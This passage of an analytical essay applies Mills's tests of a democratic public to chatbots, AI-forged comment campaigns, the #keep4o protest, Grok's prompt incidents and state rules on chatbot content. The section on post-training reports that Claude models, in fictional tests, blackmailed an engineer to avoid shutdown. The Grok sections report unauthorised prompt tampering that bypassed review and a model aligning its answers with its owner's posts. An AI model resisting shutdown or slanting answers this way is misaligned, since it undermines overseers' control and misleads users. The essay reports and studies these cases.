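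Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline that appeared to come from constituents. The constituents had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments on air-quality rules that bore their names. Speak4, the firm running that campaign, also advertises its use of AI, but Takemura notes that nobody has established whether AI wrote the comments.

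A system can also send comments that people have agreed to but barely thought about. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets people register an objection to housing projects once and then sends it to every project under review. Each objection comes from a real person, who may know nothing about the project.

### Why a full inbox means less

An official learns from a letter what the writer thinks and that the writer cared enough to spend time on it. When letters take almost no effort to produce, their number is a much weaker sign of how many people care.

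Suppose an official thinks opposition to a rule is equally likely to be widespread or narrow. If people have to write their own letters, 20,000 might arrive in half the cases where opposition is widespread and in 1% of those where it is narrow. An official who receives 20,000 letters should then be 98% confident that opposition is widespread (0.5 / 0.51). Now suppose a consultant can arrange the same number for a fee, so that 20,000 letters also arrive in 40% of the cases where opposition is narrow. The official should then be only 56% confident (0.5 / 0.9), slightly more than the 50% before any letters arrived.

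The possibility of forged letters harms honest writers even if nobody has forged one in their case. An official who knows that someone could easily have produced the letters has reason to discount all of them. Campaigns used form letters long before language models, but the identical wording made them easy to recognise. Software that words each letter differently can make one campaign look like thousands of separate decisions to write.

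Officials can rely on signals that are harder to produce, such as attendance at meetings. About 250 people joined the Southern California board's meeting, online or in person, but meetings favour people with a free day. A secure website could check that commenters exist, but not how much thought they had given to their comments. Checking identities would also give the agency more control over who could comment and how, and Mills associated such control with a mass.

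### Help for people who seldom write

Klink's defence was that the district had informed people badly about the cost of the rules, and that CiviClick had made it "easy for them to voice their concerns". The second point is a good argument for writing tools in general, whatever the truth about these emails. Public comment favours people who write fluently, understand official language and have spare time, or who can pay somebody to write for them. A night-shift worker who can dictate a complaint in Spanish and get back a clear letter in English has gained an outlet for an opinion. Such tools let more people speak to the authorities, as Mills's criteria require.

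The benefit depends on where the letter's reasons come from. If the worker explains that the wiring in an old flat cannot power an electric heater, and a chatbot puts this into good English, the official learns something from the person affected. The official learns only what the campaign thinks if its software supplies the reasons and the worker just clicks "send". A tool that asks the user questions before it writes anything would probably produce more letters that give the worker's own reasons.

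Letters also keep their value better as a source of reasons than as a measure of how many people hold a view. The district can check whether old flats have inadequate wiring, whoever or whatever wrote the letter, and one good letter may be enough. But someone still has to find that letter among 20,000. If officials use another model to sort or summarise the inbox, the worker's point will reach them only if the model keeps it.

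### Asking a model instead of people

An official who no longer trusts the inbox could commission a poll or, more cheaply, poll simulated respondents. Researchers describe a person to a language model, for example by age, income and party, and ask it to answer as that person would. By repeating this with a thousand descriptions, they get something that looks like a survey.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested the method in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of Americans in a national election survey and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but its answers varied less, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from the real ones. Small changes in wording altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt over three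 months. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need real surveys to find out.

Even an accurate simulation of poll respondents would fail Mills's third criterion. Answering a poll is a small political act. People can refuse, say that the question is badly framed, or change their minds after an argument with a neighbour and give an answer nobody expected. A simulated respondent's answer requires no action from the person it stands for, who may never learn of it. Simulation is easier to defend as a way to test a questionnaire before real people see it. The Habermas Machine also predicts opinions, but it leaves the final choice to the people concerned.

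### Consultations that lead to a decision

Random invitations protect a consultation from floods of comments, because a campaign cannot add participants. In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages at random to recruit about 450 people for an online assembly on fraud and false information. They talked in small video groups with an automated moderator. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements, a measure the assembly had supported.

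The assembly comes closer to Mills's public than 20,000 emails do, because its participants heard one another's reasons and a binding law followed. But it had no power to bind parliament, which might have passed a similar law anyway. The ministry also chose the subject and the date. Tenants with a grievance of their own cannot wait for a random text message, so they need a way to act without being invited.

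OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec also affected a decision, but the participants had no way to overrule the company.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, ChatGPT's users tried to reverse a decision by OpenAI. On 7 August the company launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", meaning no interval in which people could still use the old model. Users protested on X under the tag #keep4o and questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Reddit. Altman soon replied there that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its Plus plan and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

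*Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to reinstate GPT-4o. By 12 August all paying users had it back by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

OpenAI's central tuning gave chatbot users a common cause even though their conversations were private, because all of them lost the same model within a short time. On X, a ranked feed, they could see that others had lost it too, so they took the step from private trouble to shared issue that Mills wanted a public to take.

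Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these.

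This study shows how protesters who felt coerced expressed themselves. The campaign later cited it as proof that people whose choice is taken away are twice as likely to join a protest, but the study cannot show that because every post in it already carried the campaign's tag.

The demands also grew beyond the return of one model. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model, even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46% of the posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to them or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 20% they wanted more control over which model they used,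 and in only 1% they wanted compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are provisional, since Wu sorted the posts with a language model and had not finished checking the results. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account, so here too the number of messages overstates the number of people.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over the chatbot's tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

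Campaigners objected that most users could not choose GPT-4o, because free accounts had no access. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, as the campaign assumed, even 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) demanded continued access, publication of the model's weights (the numbers others would need to run it) and a public apology. It also complained that 15 days was not enough notice, and called on subscribers to cancel together on 13 February if OpenAI refused. OpenAI removed the model that day as planned.

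Cancelling a subscription was the users' strongest action, because it did not depend on a channel that OpenAI controlled. It was also hard for anyone who used ChatGPT for work, and Lai found that many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service, so they could not take it to a competitor. The August protest also had the advantage of coming during a product launch, whereas by February OpenAI had replacements that most users had accepted.

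Other people wanted GPT-4o gone. In its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the Tech Justice Law Project, which is involved in lawsuits against OpenAI, accused the model of encouraging suicide and detaching people from reality. A public can decide against some of its members, so the campaign's defeat doesn't by itself show that users were a mass. But the campaigners and the model's critics had no common forum for settling the matter and no vote on the outcome, and OpenAI decided when to restore and withdraw the model.

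The campaign continued with smaller demands. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report, calls the restoration in August 2025 the campaign's only victory. In February 2026, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October, OpenAI had not responded, and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the company's programming interface, but OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the last of the standard text versions on 14 January 2027.

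## Who decides what a chatbot says

OpenAI owns GPT-4o and runs ChatGPT, so it could withdraw the model over its users' objections, and it can decide how ChatGPT answers a question about rent control. Mills's fourth criterion, a discussion's autonomy from institutions, concerns this kind of power. The Nazis used block wardens to reach into people's discussions. A chatbot company doesn't need wardens, because every conversation already runs on its computers and its model writes one side of it.

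### Six places to shape an answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rents. An organisation can affect the answer at six points, some of them months before the tenant asks.

| Point of control | Who can change it | How fast | What users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and indirectly anyone who publishes or withholds text | Months, with a new model | Usually a general description |
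| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who has the weights of an open model | Days to weeks | Only the resulting behaviour |
| Written behaviour rules | The developer's policy staff | A day to rewrite, longer to train into the model | The full text at some companies |
| System prompt | Whoever operates the service, sometimes a single employee | Minutes | The full text at a few companies |
| Retrieved sources | The operator of the search software, and the sites it searches | Minutes | Links to the pages used |
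| Filters | The operator | Minutes to hours | A blocked answer, but not the rule behind it |

A developer chooses which texts to train on and in what proportions, though nobody reads more than a tiny part of them. If those texts contain ten articles by landlords for every one by a tenants' union, the model will probably produce the landlords' arguments more readily. Jungherr and Schroeder (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, argue that models also lean towards the average of their data. A model that translates or edits an unusual complaint may fall back on common phrases and remove the details that gave the complaint its meaning. They expect this to hide challenges to the political status quo, even if nobody intends it. Post-training can pull a model away from that average in a direction the developer chooses.

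Developers train a model to follow written rules mainly during post-training. In one method, a model checks draft answers against the rules and rewrites the drafts, and the developer then trains on the rewritten versions. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution", a long statement of how Claude should act and why. Companies rarely publish the thousands of examples and scores they use to train a model to follow such a document.

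A change to the system prompt takes effect quickly, because the model processes the prompt again in every conversation. An operator who adds "always mention the effect on housing supply" can change every answer about rent control the same day. The operator may not be the model's developer. For example, a property website can build a chatbot on another company's model and write its own system prompt, and a tenant who uses it may not know that the website has an interest in the answer.

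Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the search software chooses which articles the model can use. Users can follow the links to those articles but can't see which ones the software left out. Filters are separate programs that block a question or a finished answer if it belongs to a forbidden category. A tenant can tell when a question has been blocked, but an answer that leaves out the tenants' side doesn't show that anything is missing.

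The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools Claude could use and did not cover the developer interface, which other companies use to build their own products.

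Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse, and it must include the system prompt. A regulator can therefore know what instructions a chatbot has while its users don't.

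### The Grok incidents

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers people on X. For some hours, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

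xAI confirmed that the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". It called the change unauthorised and said that it broke the company's own policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that somebody had got round the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of the prompts, according to SpaceDaily. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) recalls. In that case the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

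Whether the person who edited the prompt had permission matters little by Mills's criterion. One person at the company changed what many people read, and none of those readers had any part in the decision. Users noticed because the instruction was so crude that it affected answers about baseball. An instruction to slightly change the emphasis on land reform, only when somebody asked about South Africa, might have lasted for months.

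In the July incident, xAI lost control of its own instructions to Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's statement that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was active for 16 hours. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, which implies that the same model would have behaved differently with different instructions.

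To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and testing whether the bad behaviour disappeared. Willison (2025) quotes the three passages xAI identified. Grok was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" in an engaging way. None of these mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech.

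Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised. Hall said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and still work by predicting the next word. In May Grok had produced political content as instructed, but in July an instruction about tone led it to produce political content that, by xAI's account, nobody at the company had wanted.

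That account comes from the company at fault, and outsiders could not repeat its tests. They could check one part of it against Grok's prompts, which xAI had begun publishing after the May incident. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, so it did not always match the prompt Grok was using.

In the same month, users found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial topics. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that users could watch it do so. According to xAI, when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match its answer to theirs (Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt to stop this.

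If the explanation is right, an owner's opinions can reach users even if the owner never orders it. A newspaper editor may also guess what the proprietor wants, but other people at the newspaper can notice and object. Users could at least see Grok's search; if the model had learned Musk's views in training, they would have seen only the answer.

### How far training gives control

Post-training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, but developers can't always predict the result. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted drastically in fictional tests, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training such behaviour out of older Claude models.

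The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But the improvement was limited to this kind of test, and models trained this way did no better on separate audits of other kinds of misconduct.

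About 3 million tokens of a different kind of example worked as well as 85 million tokens of the other kind, and carried over better. In these conversations, a user described an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice that followed Anthropic's constitution. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

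Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can determine what a model learns from later training. They trained models on texts about different sets of written rules, then on identical examples of good behaviour, and the models learned different values. Nobody could have predicted this from the examples alone, so if a company disclosed only its examples, outsiders still could not tell from them what values its model would learn.

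Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's research on the internal workings of models, is less optimistic about alignment training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results are also becoming harder to check, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

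These experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, and political answers may be easier or harder to control. Still, the results suggest that a company is unlikely to get fairness in every conversation by writing "be fair about rent control" into its rules. Training a model on a hundred balanced answers about rent control might leave it as one-sided as before about tariffs.

Users do not gain autonomy when a company's control over its chatbot is imperfect. When Grok departed from xAI's intentions, its users had no more say than usual in what it told them. They could complain, and xAI thanked those who had reported the abuse, but only xAI could change the instructions.

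### China's rules for chatbots

Governments can use the same points of control by giving the companies orders. China does this most openly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

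A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than stay silent on politics. The standard also tells providers not to use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

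In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contained more false statements.

This pattern could have two causes. The Chinese internet has been censored for decades, so a model trained on it might lack the information, or the companies might have trained their models to avoid it. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models were also more evasive in English, where uncensored material is plentiful, and that the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages. This suggests deliberate training more than missing data, although the two are hard to separate from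 outside the companies.

In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's website sometimes saw the chatbot begin an answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, then saw the text vanish and an apology take its place. A filter separate from the model had removed the answer. People who downloaded DeepSeek's open weights and ran the model themselves avoided the filter, but the model's training still affected its answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Open weights thus let outsiders reverse some of a government's influence, though most users will stay with the app and its defaults.

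### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no comparable law on what chatbots may tell the public, but the federal government is a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its main demands, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), are that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" that must not distort answers. Singling out one side's programme is itself a political judgement, so the order can be read as a demand for neutrality or for a particular slant.

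Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily find out about them. This exception bears directly on Mills's argument. It makes concealment part of the offence, so an openly conservative or socialist chatbot would seem to be allowed.

The rules have since become less uniform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause based on "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along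 with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

The government still kept considerable power. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, notes that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's output noticeably more biased or less truthful, but ordinary users have no right to be told.

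The day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon issued contract templates that still refer to "Unbiased AI Principles". In its memo, the Pentagon requires compliance with the White House's directives but lets each part of the department adapt the language. Vendors must supply enough information for officials to judge whether a model complies, though the Pentagon acknowledges that a vendor further from the original developer will have less to provide.

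All of this applies to models the government buys. A company could train a separate version for federal customers and leave its public chatbot alone. It might also find one model cheaper than two, and then the government's preferences would shape the public chatbot too. Public evidence doesn't show which approach companies are taking. A contractor that wants to keep its federal sales still has a reason to avoid answers that officials might call ideological, and the open-ended list of test factors makes it hard to predict which answers those are.

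### Measuring political slant

If outsiders could reliably measure a model's slant, they could check both the companies and the governments that pressure them. Three large attempts in 2025 defined slant differently and reached partly different results.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Raters saw the most leftward slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. xAI's models ranked second, even though Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, raters saw less slant, so an operator could probably reduce perceived slant for all users by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

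OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults, such as giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or inflaming the user's view. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and that strongly liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias.

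Anthropic tested chatbots for unequal treatment with 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their politics, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Claude graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

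Both methods ranked Google's models among the most balanced and OpenAI's lower. Grok came close to the top of Anthropic's list but near the bottom of the raters'. The versions of Grok differed, which may explain some of this gap. But a model can also write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when asked a plain question. The raters would notice that lean, but Anthropic's pairs would not reveal it.

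OpenAI's figure for bias is 0.01%, whereas raters saw a slant on most questions. Much of the difference arises because OpenAI's figure covers all ChatGPT traffic. Most people use ChatGPT for homework, recipes or computer code, so even a model that was biased in every political answer would have a low rate. OpenAI's graders also looked for specific faults, while the raters could call any answer slanted, including one that was accurate but unwelcome. Neither method can establish what a perfectly neutral answer about rent control would contain. If most economists think that caps reduce the supply of housing, a chatbot may look biased for giving that view more space, even though giving both sides equal space may be misleading.

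Both companies chose their own test questions and used AI models to grade the answers. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders. This makes it less likely that Claude's grading was biased towards Claude's own answers. It is weaker evidence that the grades were right, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Newer models have since replaced those in all three studies.

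A chatbot with a perfect score for treating both parties fairly would still not satisfy Mills's fourth criterion, which concerns who controls a discussion, not how they use that control. The company that runs the chatbot could change it later, so users would depend on the company to keep it fair.

### Publishing the rules

Mills contrasted manipulation, which is secret, with authority, which is explicit and which people obey more or less voluntarily. In *The Power Elite* he explained that manipulation becomes a problem where people have concentrated power but no authority, or where they have authority and prefer not to show it. A fully authoritarian state has little need of manipulation because it can give orders, and there is little opportunity for it in a fully democratic state, where authority belongs to the public.

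By this definition, the edited prompt of May 2025 was clumsy manipulation while it lasted. The tenant who gets an answer from a property website with hidden instructions is also being manipulated. China's Interim Measures are authority, since the government published them under its own name. An individual answer under those rules can still be manipulative if it gives a smooth but incomplete account of 1989, because the user may not realize that a limit exists, as they would after a refusal.

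Publishing a chatbot's behaviour rules helps users judge its answers. A user who knows that ChatGPT is instructed to present several sides of a disputed question can give less weight to its balance, or complain when an answer is one-sided. How much this helps depends on whether the company uses the rules it publishes. Jungherr and Schroeder distinguish transparency, where an organisation documents its own workings, from "assessability", where outsiders can examine those workings and their effects. Willison's comparison of xAI's explanation with its published prompts is a small example of assessability. It worked because both texts were public and should have matched.

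Published rules are also hard for users to apply to a particular answer. The rules run to many pages, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a model may follow them in one setting and not in another. A tenant who gets a one-sided answer cannot tell whether it came from a published rule or from something the rules would not show, such as a gap in the training, an operator's hidden prompt or poor search results.

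Some companies have invited the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about equally capable. Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3, the next generation of its public chatbot.

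OpenAI's later consultation on the Model Spec also ended with the company choosing what to accept. Such consultations make power more open and better informed, but they do not turn it into the authority Mills associated with democracy, because participants could neither insist on a principle nor remove the people who rejected it. Users can switch to another company, which gives their consent some meaning. But they wouldn't have written that company's rules either, and anyone whose employer or school supplies the chatbot may not be able to switch.

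Mills's term "authority" fits chatbots awkwardly because it implies obedience, and nobody has to obey a chatbot. A company has open authority over the model, which then influences people who are free to ignore it. Influence over opinion often works best on people who are unaware of it, so publication matters more here than it would for a law, which binds people who know about it.

### Chat logs, advertising and the police

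So far this section has covered institutions that talk to people, but Mills's most severe examples were of institutions that listened to them through informers. An informer had to be recruited, could be in only one room at a time, and might forget or lie, whereas a chatbot company usually has a written record of everything each user has typed.

Users do not fully control whether that record survives. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The obligation lasted until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Sam Altman has pointed out that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of conversations with a doctor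 or a lawyer.

Police can ask for the records too. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a case where investigators were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect had mentioned two harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*, and investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed them. The case was serious and a judge had approved the search, but the same method could identify the author of any remark, including an attack on the town's largest employer, if a court or a less scrupulous government wanted the name.

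Companies also report some users without being asked. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it scans conversations for plans to harm others and passes suspicious conversations to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it did not report people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

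Companies have been under pressure to report more to the authorities. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police because it saw no imminent threat. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and the company said it would change its criteria for alerting the authorities. A neighbour who heard such plans would probably have been right to report them. But Mills was worried about informers who reported opinions, and an operator need only change the instructions of a system that detects threats to make it detect dissent.

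Advertising gives companies a reason to use what people tell a chatbot. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts people see on its platforms in most countries. It said it would leave out religion, political views, health and some other sensitive subjects. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers. It also said that advertisements would not appear beside conversations about politics or health, and that advertisers would not see what users had written. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would carry no advertising.

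If OpenAI keeps those promises, an estate agent can pay to appear below an answer about rents but not to change it. Users have to take this largely on trust, because they could spot a labelled advertisement but not a slight change in how often the answer mentions buying a home. Personal details added little to persuasion in the British experiments, but those details came from short surveys, and chat logs hold far more of what Mills's opinion managers wanted to know.

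Fear of being watched can silence people even if nobody is punished. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by 20% to 30%, though reading them was legal. It is less clear whether people hold back from chatbots in the same way. Many users type intimate confessions, which suggests that suspicion is far from universal, and most of them probably never think about their conversations being logged.

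A tenant who does think about it can run an open model on a home computer. No company then keeps a record, adds a system prompt or places an advertisement. The developer's training still shapes the answers, but the developer can no longer change them overnight.

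## Objections to Mills's test and ways to repair it

When Mills wrote, a medium that failed one of his criteria usually failed the others too. A radio network reached millions from one studio, so listeners could not reply, and whoever ran the studio controlled what they heard. The lack of replies was therefore good reason to suspect central control. This connection does not hold for chatbots, which answer every user even though a few companies set their behaviour.

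### Three assumptions that fail

Mills assumed that other people would hear a reply, as they would in a town hall, but his definition does not require it. A chatbot user can therefore meet the definition by answering promptly, safely and with some effect, even though no other user hears the reply.

Mills also assumed that central control would take the form of one-way broadcasting, which prevents replies. A medium that allows replies can still be centrally controlled. Overlooking this did little harm while no medium could answer millions of people separately, but it is misleading with chatbots, because the post-training that makes a model concede a point politely can also determine which points it never raises.

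Finally, Mills assumed that every speaker was a person with a stake in the matter. When a landlord argues against capping rents, tenants can allow for the landlord's interest, and they can complain next year if the promised new flats are not built. The result will also affect the landlord. A chatbot has no such stake. Its company has interests, but a user can't easily work out how they affect an answer about housing.

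### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, is an extreme case of speakers without a stake. It has forums, threaded comments and votes like Reddit, but only AI agents may post. These agents are language models connected to software that lets them act without a person directing each step. People set them up and then watch. *Chatty Machines and Silent Humans* (Cho, 2026) observes that people have no right to intervene in these conversations, whereas Habermas always assumed that the participants in a public sphere were human.

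Moltbook would meet Mills's first two criteria if judged only by its rules. Every agent may post, and any agent may immediately answer any other in front of the same audience, without risking a job or customers.

The agents make little use of this freedom. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the network's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents were active. Almost 95% of posts received a comment, typically within half a minute, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the second replied to the first only about 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of other messages. Two of the seven most copied messages advertised a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, so somebody other than the agents may have had a stake in those.

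*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes a larger collection, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, but Holtz points out that such patterns also arise in networks where nobody is holding a conversation. Attention was also very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

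Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents influenced one another. They compared what an agent posted before and after it commented on another agent's post. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have moved closer in meaning to that post. Any shift toward it was about the same as toward randomly chosen posts from the same day. Votes also had no measurable effect on what agents posted next. The researchers call this "interaction without influence". Their method is coarse because it would miss an agent that conceded a point in one thread and then went back to its usual subjects.

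What agents post seems to depend more on how people set them up. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes their posts largely to the text each agent is processing when it posts, including instructions on how to behave and a file describing its identity.

Language models can affect one another when they converse. Levine (2026), in *semantic collapse in LLMs and in human affairs*, describes experiments by Kong, Lai, Piao and Evans in which five models talked together and the range of ideas narrowed every time. Posts on Moltbook stayed varied, perhaps because the agents there rarely answered one another.

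### Whom the old publics left out

Mills could use the classic public as a measure even though he called it a fairy tale, but it would be a poor measure if the ideal itself were bad. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser gave reasons to think the ideal was at least badly formulated.

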